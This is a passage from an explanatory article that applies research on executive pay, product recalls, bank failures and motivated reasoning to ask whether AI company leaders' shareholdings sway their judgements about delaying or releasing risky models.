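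Delta is a poor indicator of how much the money matters to the executive, so some researchers compare it with annual pay. *The CEO Shareholder*, a guide from FCLTGlobal, a non-profit that promotes long-term investing, explains one such measure, by the economists Edmans, Gabaix and Landier. Amodei's incentive is very strong by this measure because his stake is much larger than his annual pay.

Vega measures how much an executive gains when the share price becomes more volatile, even if its average doesn't change. Suppose a share costs $100 and a chief executive can choose between two plans, each with two equally likely results.

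| Average value to the executive | Careful plan: share ends at $90 or $110 | Risky plan: share ends at $50 or $150 |
|---|---|---|
| One share | $100 | $100 |
| An option to buy one share at $100 | $5 | $25 |
| An award of one share if the price reaches $140 | $0 | $75 |

The shareholder has no financial reason to prefer either plan. The option holder prefers the risky one, because the option is worth nothing at $50 or $90, but worth $50 if the share reaches $150. The award works the same way, except that it pays nothing below the target. The option and the award can both reward a plan that is bad for shareholders. If the risky plan's worse result were $20 instead of $50, the share would be worth only $85 on average, but the option and the award would be worth as much as before.

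Guay (1999), in *The sensitivity of CEO wealth to equity risk*, found that stock options, unlike ordinary shares, significantly increased how much chief executives' wealth depended on risk. But options also magnify gains and losses, so an executive who hates losing money may become more careful after receiving them.

Amodei and Zuckerberg have very little vega (sensitivity of wealth to stock volatility) because they hold almost nothing but shares. Musk has more because of his performance awards. Tesla's market value is still too low to earn him the first instalment of its award. If it fell further, he would lose money on the Tesla shares he already owns, but he would not lose any instalment he had earned. Altman's chance of a future grant of OpenAI stock also resembles an option, since it could make him very rich but its value can't fall below zero.

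### The cost of a 10% fall

| Leader | What they hold | Value | Loss if it falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 5.12 billion SpaceX shares and options, at $135 | $688 billion | $69 billion |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 13.4% of Meta, at its October 2026 price | $238 billion | $23.8 billion |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI stake, at the November 2026 valuation | $44 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Dario Amodei | 240.6 million Anthropic shares, at $97.17 | $23.4 billion | $2.3 billion |
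| Sam Altman | No direct stake in OpenAI | $0 | $0 |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Amodei's $2.3 billion loss is calculated before any gifts. If he fulfils his pledge to donate, about $470 million of that loss would be his own. Anthropic closed at $121.04 on 3 December, according to 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026). At that price, a 10% fall would cost him $2.9 billion.

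Altman would lose money through his interest in Y Combinator, the size of which is unknown. His startups are a larger risk. If a fall in OpenAI's value also cut Helion's value by 10%, he would lose about $460 million at Helion's June valuation, assuming he has kept his shares.

Sundar Pichai's two performance awards from 2026 have a combined target value of $126 million, so a 10% fall in Alphabet's share price would cost him $12.6 million on those awards, plus his losses on other Alphabet stock.

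A 10% fall in value is also less likely at a company with other large businesses. AI made up a fifth of SpaceX's value at the February merger price, so if the AI business lost 10% of its value and nothing else changed, SpaceX would lose 2% and Musk would lose about $14 billion.

The dollar amounts also exaggerate how differently the founders would feel about the loss. Economists often assume that people care about proportional changes in wealth, so going from $1 million to $2 million matters as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. If so, losing a tenth of their fortunes would be equally unpleasant for Musk and Amodei, although Musk would lose 30 times as much money. The effect on each person then depends on how much of their wealth is in the company. If each company lost a tenth of its value, an employee with half of their savings in Anthropic shares would lose 5% of their wealth,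 and Altman would lose close to none of his.

### Do investors punish a delay?

A short delay should cost a company fairly little if its customers wait. If investors discount future profits by 10% a year, receiving all of those profits six weeks late would lower the company's value by about 1.1%, which would reduce the value of Amodei's stake by roughly $260 million. This overstates the loss, because a company that delays its next model can keep selling its current ones. The loss would reach 10% only if the company permanently lost many customers to competitors.

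The delay may also prevent an accident. If an accident would halve the company's value, a delay that costs 1.1% of that value breaks even if it makes the accident 2.2 percentage points less likely. Shareholders who care only about money would want the delay if it reduced the risk by more than that.

The closest thing to a real test came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well the model follows human intentions and values). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

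Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). They closed 15.9% higher, and Amodei's stake gained about $3.5 billion on the day he announced the delay.

Investors had several other reasons to buy, so the rise doesn't show that they liked the delay. 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) reported rumours that Anthropic's November revenue was better than expected. Nolan mentions separate rumours that weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which would be alarming but would also suggest that Anthropic had a very capable model. The recovery had also begun earlier. AiSeek, citing CNBC, noted that this was the second trading day in a row with a gain of more than 10%.

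Anthropic's shares also move a lot without any safety news. On 20 November, their second day of trading, they fell by more than 10% before the market opened. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) linked the fall to a worldwide sell-off. 快科技 attributes the large swings partly to the small share of the company's stock that was available to trade. One delay is enough to rule out a crash, but if daily moves of about 10% are normal and a delay really lowers the price by 3%, an analyst would need more than 40 similar delays to detect the effect reliably.

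OpenAI's funding terms are also weak evidence against a large penalty. Its valuation rose by almost half between March and November 2026, despite a pause in training that summer. But OpenAI had to extend the latest round, and the valuation might have been higher without the pause.

Investors reacted worse when the leaders of several companies called for the whole industry to slow down. On 14 September, the first trading day after those calls, Nvidia's shares fell by 3.3%, AMD's by 4%, and those of the memory makers Micron and Sandisk by about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). All four fell by at least two percentage points more than the Nasdaq, which lost 0.5% as measured by a fund that tracks it, or 1% according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

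These companies sell to nearly every AI developer, so a delay at one developer hardly affects them, while a general slowdown could leave them with unsold chips. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in September, so they had no daily share price. Investors were also reacting to a proposal that might never take effect. If they saw a 10% chance of a slowdown that would cut Nvidia's value by a third (invented figures), they would value its shares about 3.3% lower. A binding law could cause a much larger fall.

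Anthropic's statements to investors suggest that a long delay would be expensive if it slowed down alone. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as ruling out most of Anthropic's slowdown proposals unless the rest of the industry joins in. He also notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. But it had $131 billion on hand even before the listing, so it could survive a few months without a new model.

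### Does safety win customers?

Amodei has long argued that safety helps sales. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he told Kahn (2025) in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. If he is right, owning shares could give a founder a reason to take more care over safety.

Some evidence supports this. Nick Johnston, who manages technology partnerships at Salesforce, told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed the company to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure. Anthropic also had more revenue than OpenAI from businesses that build AI models into their own products, $3.1 billion against $2.9 billion, according to figures the companies gave investors in the summer of 2025. A survey by Menlo Ventures gave Anthropic about a third of the business market and OpenAI a quarter, but Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes the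 numbers.

These figures show that Anthropic sold well to businesses, but not that safety was the reason. Kahn concludes that businesses were choosing Anthropic largely because its models were better at tasks they cared about, especially coding. The design company Figma, for example, chose Claude for one product because of the code it wrote.

The safety that businesses pay for is also different from the safety at stake in a threshold judgement. A bank wants a model that doesn't leak its secrets or invent facts, and it can check for both. But it can't easily tell whether the next model could help someone build a biological weapon, and most victims of an attack would not be its customers. A developer can therefore earn more by making its models reliable and still lose money by holding back a dangerous one.

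Anthropic has also lost a customer by refusing to relax its rules to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. Courts have so far disagreed about whether the designation is lawful. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or not buy at all (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

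Investors seemed to mind much less. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported that they valued Anthropic at $965 billion about three months after the dispute became public. That was nearly three times the figure under discussion in January. Growth in its other business evidently outweighed the lost federal contracts. A stand that kept Anthropic from selling its best model to everyone would be a harder test.

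### Why the date of a delay matters

A brief fall in the share price costs a shareholder nothing unless they have to sell at the low price or the company issues new shares at that price, which permanently dilutes existing owners.

The hypothetical company from earlier is worth $200 billion, and its leader owns 2%. It wants to raise $20 billion, and a safety delay temporarily lowers its value by 10%.

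| | Company raises money before the fall | Company raises money during the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the new money | $200 billion | $180 billion |
| New investors' share | 9.1% | 10% |
| Leader's share afterwards | 1.82% | 1.80% |
| Leader's wealth once the value recovers to $220 billion | $4.00 billion | $3.96 billion |

The leader permanently loses $40 million because the delay came just before the funding round. The same delay a year later would cost the leader nothing if the company did not need money and the share price recovered.

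The sums in a large listing are much bigger. Anthropic and its selling shareholders, including co-founders, raised $119.5 billion in November, Dina reported. At a 10% lower price, the same shares would have raised about $12 billion less. Amodei announced the delay eleven days after trading began, when a fall in the share price could no longer affect that sum. The timing was convenient for shareholders, but it does not show that anyone chose the date for that reason.

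The dates when lock-ups expire are also sensitive. Anthropic will review the delay in January and may extend it. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), up to 303 million restricted shares become available for sale on 5 January and another 353 million on 19 January. Holders who plan to sell in January have a reason to hope for good news that month. A further 1.7 billion shares become available soon after the company publishes its annual results.

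The founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell or give away large amounts of stock. A delay this winter will probably have little effect on the price by then, so it should cost them less than one announced the following autumn, just before the restrictions end. Anthropic considered unusually long lock-ups before it listed, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. Long lock-ups also help safety, because people who cannot sell for a year have less reason to worry about a few weeks of low share prices.

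OpenAI may be entering a period when safety delays are costly. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's funding round was still open in December and that the company plans to go public in 2027. A delay before either sale could lower the price of new shares and dilute the stakes of Brockman, the staff and the foundation more.

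## Do executives paid in shares take more risks?

Stock options probably make chief executives take somewhat more risk. Ordinary shares expose their owners to losses as well as gains, but owning them does not reliably make executives careful. Medical device makers whose chief executives owned more shares were slower to recall faulty products. In the 2008 banking crisis, banks whose leaders had more money at stake did worse.

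Findings that link share-based pay to risk-taking are hard to interpret because boards choose how to pay executives. A board that wants bold decisions may hire a bold person and pay them in options. Options would then be correlated with risk-taking even if they changed nobody's behaviour.

### Options and product recalls

*Throwing caution to the wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) studied 386 chief executives of companies that made food, drinks, personal care products, drugs or medical devices. It measured the proportion of each executive's pay over two years that came as stock options, then counted the company's product recalls in the following year. The data run from 2004 to 2011 and include recalls for dangers ranging from temporary illness to death.

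NC State ERM Initiative's *Throwing Caution to the Wind* reports that companies that paid their leaders more in options were more likely to have a product recall, and had more of them. The researchers think options lead executives to favour aggressive decisions over thorough ones, which leads to more mistakes in designing, producing and distributing products. The same source reports that earlier work by Sanders and Hambrick found option pay led to big losses more often than big gains.

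In a university article about the recall study, Gilroy (2015) reports that founders were "more or less immune" to the effect of options, perhaps because they care more about protecting their company than about a large payout. Morgenson (2015), in *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*, adds that founders tend to own a lot of shares and to see their own reputation as tied to the company's. If owning shares makes founders careful, Amodei's stake is reassuring, but if they are careful because they are attached to the company, Altman could be just as careful without a stake. The study did not test awards of ordinary shares, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

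It also does not prove that options caused the recalls. A company that launches many new products might both pay in options and make more mistakes. A recall is also partly the company's own decision, so few recalls can mean either that its products are safe or that it is reluctant to admit they aren't.

### Larger stakes, slower recalls

*CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* examines chief executives' share ownership, rather than their option pay, across 2,144 recalls by 50 listed medical device makers between 2002 and 2015. The more of the company a chief executive owned, the longer the company took to recall a faulty device. A stake 2 percentage points larger was associated with 26 more days of delay, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Device recall delays linked to CEO stock shares, study finds*. The effect was stronger for the most dangerous defects.

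The delays also cost shareholders money, because share prices fell more after slow recalls than after quick ones. A chief executive who cared only about the share price should therefore have acted quickly once a recall was certain. Perhaps those with large stakes hoped to avoid a recall altogether.

Of these studies, the one on recalls is the closest to judging whether an AI model has crossed a risk threshold. In both decisions, the evidence of danger may be unclear at first, acting on it costs money immediately, and waiting might show that the alarm was false. But the study covers only 50 companies. It compared similar companies and checked whether slow recalls could explain the ownership stakes rather than the reverse, but the stakes could not be assigned at random.

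Stock options may also affect what companies tell the public about a defect. *Mixed Gambles in Product Recalls* (2025) links these options to the tactics companies use to manage impressions of a recall.

### When the timing of a grant is nearly random

To show that options cause risk-taking, researchers need grants that grow for reasons unrelated to a company's plans. Shue and Townsend found such grants in data on large and medium-sized US companies from 1992 to 2010 (*How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, 2017).

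Many boards set option pay in cycles, usually two years long. Under one common plan, a chief executive receives options worth the same amount each year until the cycle ends, when the amount tends to jump. Companies start their cycles in different years. Shue and Townsend used the length of each executive's past cycle to predict the next jump, then checked whether risk rose more in that year than in others.

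Some boards give executives options worth the same amount each year. Others give the same number of options, so the grant becomes more valuable when the share price rises. Part of that rise comes from the whole industry doing well, which no single executive controls. Shue and Townsend compared how risk at the two groups of companies responded to the same industry-wide movements.

Both methods gave similar results. Granting 10% more options made the share price 2.8% to 4.2% more volatile, which would raise a typical company's annual volatility from 29% to about 30%. Risk did not rise significantly when a new cycle was due but the grant did not grow, which makes it more likely that the options caused the increase.

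Nearly half of the extra volatility came from borrowing, which makes shares riskier because lenders get paid before shareholders. The researchers found no clear effect on investment, so this is better evidence that options change a company's finances than that they make its products dangerous. The effect looked about twice as large in finance and high technology, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some boards may also want the extra risk. Chicago Booth's *Should you give your CEO stock options* describes a moderate increase in options as a way to encourage overly cautious executives.

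New grants had three to five times as much effect when they were large relative to the options an executive already held. By the same logic, Musk's performance awards may change his behaviour less than they would change a hired manager's, because he already owns shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Workplace violations and studies that found nothing

*CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* studies harm to employees by counting penalties for breaking safety and labour laws at 1,916 US companies from 2000 to 2018. It measures incentives by vega, an executive's gain from a more volatile share price. An increase of one standard deviation in vega was associated with 6.7% more violations. The average company had 0.406 violations a year, so this amounts to roughly one extra violation per company every 37 years.

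The study traces the link to heavier workloads and cuts in safety-related spending. The link was weaker at companies whose directors were less busy, which suggests that an attentive board can limit the effect.

In 2005, a new accounting rule made companies deduct the cost of options from their reported profits. Many then granted fewer options, and violations fell. Monika Tarsalewska, speaking about the study to HR Grapevine (2025), said the rule had "made a significant difference". But Shue and Townsend warn against relying on this rule as an experiment. It affected all companies at once, leaving no comparison group, and many companies replaced options with other stock awards. Some of these awards paid out only above a target, much as options do.

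Other researchers have used the same rule and found little effect. The workplace study cites Hayes and colleagues (2012), who found little evidence that companies invested or borrowed more cautiously after cutting options. It also cites Bouslah and colleagues (2018), who found that vega was correlated with socially irresponsible behaviour before 2007 but not afterwards.

Rousseau, Kim and colleagues (2023) combined the results of many studies in *Does chief executive compensation predict financial performance or inaccurate financial reporting*. According to Carrier Management (2024), they found that bonuses had a small effect on a company's return on assets the following year and that stock options had none. This weakens a common argument for option pay, that it makes companies perform better. It does not contradict the evidence on risk, since an executive can take more risks without changing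 average profits.

### Bank chiefs who lost their own money

The 2008 crisis was a test of whether large personal holdings stop executives from leading their companies into disaster. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) examined 95 US banks. At the end of 2006, their median chief executive held $35.6 million in the bank's shares and options, about eight times a year's pay.

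Banks whose chief executives had the largest such stakes lost more than other banks, which suggests that the stakes did not make those leaders careful. Shares returned 9.6 percentage points less between July 2007 and December 2008 at banks where the chief executive had nearly five times as much to gain from a 1% rise in the share price. This comparison allows for the bank's size and its share performance in 2006. Option pay and cash bonuses had no clear effect of their own. For options, this is not very surprising, because the share price was below the exercise price for only 12% of them at the end of 2006, so most behaved much like shares.

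The bank chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, with a median loss of $5.1 million. More than three quarters reported no sales during the crisis, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no trades that would have protected them against a fall in the share price. They conclude that the executives took risks they believed were good for shareholders and for themselves.

The link between large stakes and poor returns may not be causal. Risky lending had pushed up bank shares for years, which made the stakes of executives at risky banks more valuable. Consistent with this, the percentage of a bank that its chief executive owned had no clear link with the bank's returns.

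### What Cayne and Fuld had already sold

*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) added up how much money the leaders of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had taken out before the two investment banks collapsed in 2008. Commentators often cited those leaders' huge losses as proof that incentives could not have been to blame.

| | James Cayne, Bear Stearns | Richard Fuld, Lehman Brothers |
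|---|---|---|
| Holdings at the start of 2000 | $360 million | $301 million |
| Cash bonuses, 2000 to 2008 | $88 million | $62 million |
| Cash from selling shares and options | $289 million | $461 million |
| Value of what remained | $12 million | $0 |
| Gain over the whole period | $28 million | $222 million |
| Paper loss since the 2007 peak | More than $900 million | $931 million |

Not counting salaries, the top five executives at Bear Stearns together made a net gain of about $660 million, and the top five at Lehman made about $410 million. Shareholders who kept their shares from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money.

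Both banks made executives wait five years before selling most of the shares they received as pay. But the executives had worked there for a long time, so they could sell another batch every year. Neither bank reclaimed any bonuses when the profits behind them turned into losses.

The two studies agree on most of the facts. In a later debate, Stulz (*Executive Compensation*) asked why Fuld would have chosen to keep about $950 million in Lehman if he had known he was taking excessive risks. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse, but argue that an executive can still have a reason to accept too high a chance of one. They stress that they have shown only that this incentive existed, not that it affected anyone's decisions.

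A leader can gain from a risk and still lose heavily when it goes wrong. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 and will stay there if it is careful. A risky strategy raises the price to $150 for a year, while nobody outside the company notices the danger. After that, the shares have a 50% chance of becoming worthless and otherwise stay at $150.

| Portion the leader sells at $150 | Average result per share |
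|---|---|
| None | $75 |
| One third | $100 |
| Half | $112.50 |
| All | $150 |

A leader who cannot sell shares does better with the careful strategy. One who can sell half gains on average from the risky strategy, though a collapse would still hurt them. Under the risky strategy, a leader with two shares could sell one for $150 and keep the other, which would end up worth either $150 or nothing.

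The example works only if buyers overlook the danger, since otherwise the price would not rise. Outsiders know very little about unreleased AI models, so they could overlook a danger in one. Selling shares because of a danger known only to insiders is illegal, but a leader who sells regularly can benefit without knowing of any particular danger.

### Losses that fall on other people

In *Lucian Bebchuk's Response on Executive Pay and the Financial Crisis*, Bebchuk argues that risk-taking depends on how soon executives can sell their shares and who else bears the losses, and he doubts that the size of a stake is the right thing to measure. Bank executives shared the interests of shareholders but not those of bondholders and others who would lose money if the bank failed. On this view, a large stake could encourage risk. He cites several studies that found more risk-taking where executives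 gained more from volatility, and one that found less where the bank owed its chief executive money, as it did its bondholders.

Stulz replies that a bad outcome does not prove that anyone took too much risk. Many banks lost money on investments that rating agencies had considered extremely safe, so more cautious executives might have bought even more of them. He also argues that better pay schemes can reduce risks that are bad for shareholders, but not risks that benefit shareholders while endangering the financial system.

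Although the two papers disagree about the crisis, neither predicts that shares alone will protect outsiders. Requiring AI leaders to keep their shares for ten years would give them a stronger reason to avoid ruining their companies, but no financial reason to prevent harm that their companies never had to pay for.

### From bank chiefs to AI leaders

The evidence on options applies only loosely to Amodei and Zuckerberg, whose stakes are almost entirely shares. The study of device recalls applies better to them because it measured share ownership. The options evidence is more relevant to Musk's performance awards and to any future grant to Altman.

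Most of these leaders are founders, while the studies mainly describe hired managers. A founder may be more attached to the company, but often has far more of their wealth in it and is harder to dismiss. Pichai and Nadella resemble the executives in the studies more closely. The stakes also differ in size. Amodei's, at Anthropic's first-day closing price, was worth more than 600 times the median bank chief's.

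Their freedom to sell varies. Anthropic's founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell large amounts, and Musk has agreed not to sell any SpaceX shares before 2027. These limits are much shorter than the five years at Bear Stearns and Lehman, and a danger that builds slowly could still be building when they end. Zuckerberg's plan to sell some of his new shares every quarter looks most like the bankers' steady sales, although he would keep half his stake in Meta even after selling all the new shares.

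Researchers could study recalls and workplace violations because there were thousands of them, and most did not threaten the company's survival. No such record exists for the disasters AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent. Even the bank failures left their leaders alive, and Fuld was richer afterward than he had been in 2000.

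## Can a financial interest change what someone believes about a danger?

It can, at least in the laboratory. People who stand to gain from one answer tend to find it more likely, and they usually still do when researchers pay them to be accurate. But the size of the effect varies a lot, some experiments have failed to find it, and none of those below involved people judging AI models.

Suppose tests suggest a 20% chance that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. One chief executive accepts that figure and releases the model anyway because the company needs the revenue, knowingly putting profit ahead of safety. Another finds several reasons to doubt the same tests and concludes, perhaps with complete sincerity, that the chance is only 2%.

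People's wishes can affect how they weigh evidence, usually without their noticing. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Because it requires no bad faith, it is harder to detect than a cynical decision, which may leave evidence such as a revealing email or a quiet sale of shares. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this process "moral seduction" and argues that professionals are often unaware how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

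### Two sides of the same accident

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, studied this bias using a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to play either the plaintiff, who wanted $100,000, or the defendant. Both sides read the same evidence and guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading it. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the evidence, and others afterwards. The pairs who learned their roles first settled less often.

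*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used the same case with 98 business students, who earned money or points towards their grade for guessing close to the judge's award, which was $30,560. In the standard version, plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than defendants'. About a third of the pairs failed to settle within half an hour, although every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment and got largely the same results.

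People may become biased in this way even without a financial interest. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had law students argue a real insider trading case in class and then predict the outcome. More than half of those who had argued for the government expected it to win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued for the other side. In most of the classes, the students had received their roles less than 40 minutes earlier. After arguing, they had nothing to gain from either prediction. They may have remembered their own side's arguments better.

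### A valuation for a client

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people who take a client's side can still judge impartially when they need to. Participants advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. They then gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million.

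The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Neither group realised how biased it was. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a similar experiment, 57% of advisers bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were.

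Some advisers received a fixed fee, while others earned more if their client got a good price. Both groups were biased, with no significant difference between them. Each group had only about 19 advisers, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. But it suggests that a safety officer on a fixed salary, or a chief executive without shares, could still be biased towards the company.

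### Farmers, bakers and electric shocks

It is hard to isolate the effect of self-interest on advisers and litigants because they also read or make one-sided arguments. *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) reports an experiment without such arguments. In it, 145 Oxford students saw charts of past wheat prices and predicted a later price between £4,000 and £16,000. The "farmers" among them earned more if that price was high, and the "bakers" earned more if it was low. Both groups also received a bonus for accuracy. Farmers' predictions averaged £452 higher than bakers', excluding 13 students who admitted to misreporting their best guesses.

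Mayraz also used the experiment to test two theories of wishful thinking. If people weigh the comfort of a false belief against its cost, the bias should follow this rule:

bias ∝ (stake × uncertainty) ÷ reward for accuracy

(Uncertainty here means the variance of the person's forecast.) A bonus five times as large should therefore have cut the gap between farmers and bakers to a fifth, from £298 to about £60. The gap with the larger bonus was £645, though the increase could easily be due to chance. Mayraz prefers a theory in which people do not make this trade-off, so its formula does not include the reward for accuracy.

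*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments involving unpleasant outcomes. In the first, 60 people briefly saw a striped pattern and had to say whether it tilted left or right. One direction meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock, whatever they answered. Participants correctly identified 72.3% of the harmless patterns but 68.6% of those that could bring a shock. The other three experiments used losses of money instead of shocks. Across all four, people were right about 78.1% of harmless patterns and 69.8% of threatening ones.

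| Experiment | Size of the bias | Reward for accuracy | Effect of a larger reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babcock and colleagues, lawsuit | $21,783 between the two sides | Money or grade points | Not tested |
| Moore and colleagues, company valuation | $7.8 million between the two sides | $3, or $6 for a successful bet | Not tested |
| Mayraz, wheat prices | £452 between the two sides | Up to £1, £2 or £5 | No reduction |
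| Engelmann and colleagues, electric shocks | 3.7 percentage points of accuracy | €1 or €20 | No significant reduction |

Paying for accuracy did not remove the bias in any of these experiments. The rewards were small, but participants in the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues took longer and reported concentrating harder when more money was at stake. In most of the tasks the extra effort didn't help, because the pattern they were judging had already disappeared.

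A larger stake did not clearly make people more biased. Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from 10 pence to £5, which made people more anxious but increased the bias by only 2.7 percentage points, an amount that could be due to chance. In Mayraz's experiment, halving the stake roughly halved the gap, but only 26 students had the smaller stake. If the size of the stake matters little, Anthropic's founders could give away 80% of their shares and remain about as biased as before, and an engineer with $1 million in shares could be as biased as Dario Amodei. However, this extrapolates from £5 to $29 billion, so it is very uncertain.

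### Failed replications

Other researchers have found less evidence of wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues report that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) could not replicate Mayraz's result and found slight pessimism instead. Coutts (2019) found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), who combined the results of many studies, found that people's wishes affected their predictions of what would happen but not the probabilities they gave.

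Engelmann and colleagues think the failures occurred because most of these experiments offered people gains instead of threatening them with losses. To test this, they gave one group £16 and took away 50 pence whenever a certain pattern appeared. Another group started with nothing and gained 50 pence for certain patterns. Both groups could expect to end up with £8. The group facing losses was 14 percentage points less accurate on the patterns that lost it money, while the group hoping for gains was slightly biased toward pessimism.

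If this is right, owning shares could distort judgement more than hoping to receive them. Amodei would lose billions of dollars if a delay hurt Anthropic's share price, while Sam Altman would only miss out on a grant he may never receive anyway. But a dangerous model is frightening in itself, so even someone with no shares has a reason to hope the tests are wrong.

### Mortgage managers and their own homes

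What people do with their own money can show whether they believe what they say. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined the personal home purchases and sales of mid-level managers who worked on packaging mortgages into securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Managers who knew that house prices were about to collapse could have sold their own homes or put off buying new ones.

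On average, they did neither. Between 2004 and 2006 they showed no more caution than lawyers and financial analysts who did not work on housing, and some groups of managers bought especially aggressively. This is good evidence that most of them sincerely believed in the market. It fits the behaviour of the bank chief executives who kept their own shares as the crisis approached.

The study is weaker evidence that money caused the belief. The lawyers also failed to foresee the crash, though their pay did not depend on mortgages. The managers may have shared a widespread mistake, or optimists about housing may have been more likely to take jobs in mortgage finance. The study is more useful as a warning against assuming that people who profit from a danger secretly know about it.

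### Why threshold judgements leave room for the bias

Motivated reasoning is strongest when the evidence is ambiguous. In the experiment with electric shocks, the bias was about 8 percentage points for the hardest patterns and 2.4 for the easiest. Mayraz found a gap of £635 for the charts that students found most uncertain and £269 for the others. Threshold judgements about AI models often depend on ambiguous evidence too.

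A small bias can change a decision when the estimated risk is close to the limit. Suppose a company releases a model only if the chance of serious danger is below 10%, and an unbiased reviewer would put that chance at 12%. A bias that lowered the estimate by four percentage points, to 8%, would allow the release. The same bias would not affect the decision if the unbiased estimate were 60%.

People also need clear feedback to learn that they are biased. Babcock and colleagues point out that a litigant would have to lose many cases to notice the problem, and could still blame unfair judges. An AI leader may get even less feedback. If each release carried a 5% chance of disaster (an invented figure), a company would have about a 60% chance of getting through ten releases safely. Its leaders could then easily conclude that their critics had been wrong every time.

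A convenient conclusion is also easier to believe when there is a flattering reason for it. An AI leader can say that a less careful rival will take over if the company holds back, that the model will speed up medical research, or that the profits will go to charity. These reasons may well be true, which makes them more dangerous in one respect, because a leader can rely on them without lying.

The experiments are only partly comparable to decisions at AI companies. Students in a laboratory usually answer alone and quickly, while companies make threshold judgements in teams over days or weeks and can run more tests when they are unsure.

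### What reduces it

More effort helps when it produces better evidence. In one experiment by Engelmann and colleagues, people had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue. Those who always counted the dots were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias. Among people who sometimes counted, a larger reward reduced the bias. More testing of an AI model could also reduce bias, but only if the tests can settle the question.

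Warning people about the bias does much less to reduce it. In earlier experiments with the motorcycle case, Babcock and colleagues told participants about the bias beforehand, but the participants expected it only in their opponents, not in themselves. Spamann reminded some students to answer as neutral observers, which also had no detectable effect.

Asking participants to list the weaknesses in their own case worked far better, cutting the gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses from $21,783 to $4,676 and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%. An AI company could similarly require the people who want to release a model to write the best case against releasing it. OpenAI's plan to produce a structured safety argument before major training runs would not achieve this if its staff only had to argue that a run was safe.

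Expertise offers only partial protection against this bias. Moore and colleagues gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting problems. Auditors who imagined working for a company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. When the auditors valued the disputed items themselves, the difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance. It was about a quarter of the gap between the buyers' and sellers' advisers, relative to the normal spread of answers. The auditors' difference may have been smaller because they were professionally trained, or because they had no real client. According to Stark and Milyavsky, earlier research shows that lawyers and law students tend to make self-serving judgements when they represent a client.

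Accountability can reduce or increase bias, depending on whom a person has to answer to. Moore and colleagues cite research in which auditors were more likely to give a favourable report when they felt accountable to the client rather than to their own firm. By the same logic, a chief executive may become more biased if they have to justify a delay to investors, and less biased if they have to justify a release to people with no financial interest.

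### Did the belief come first?

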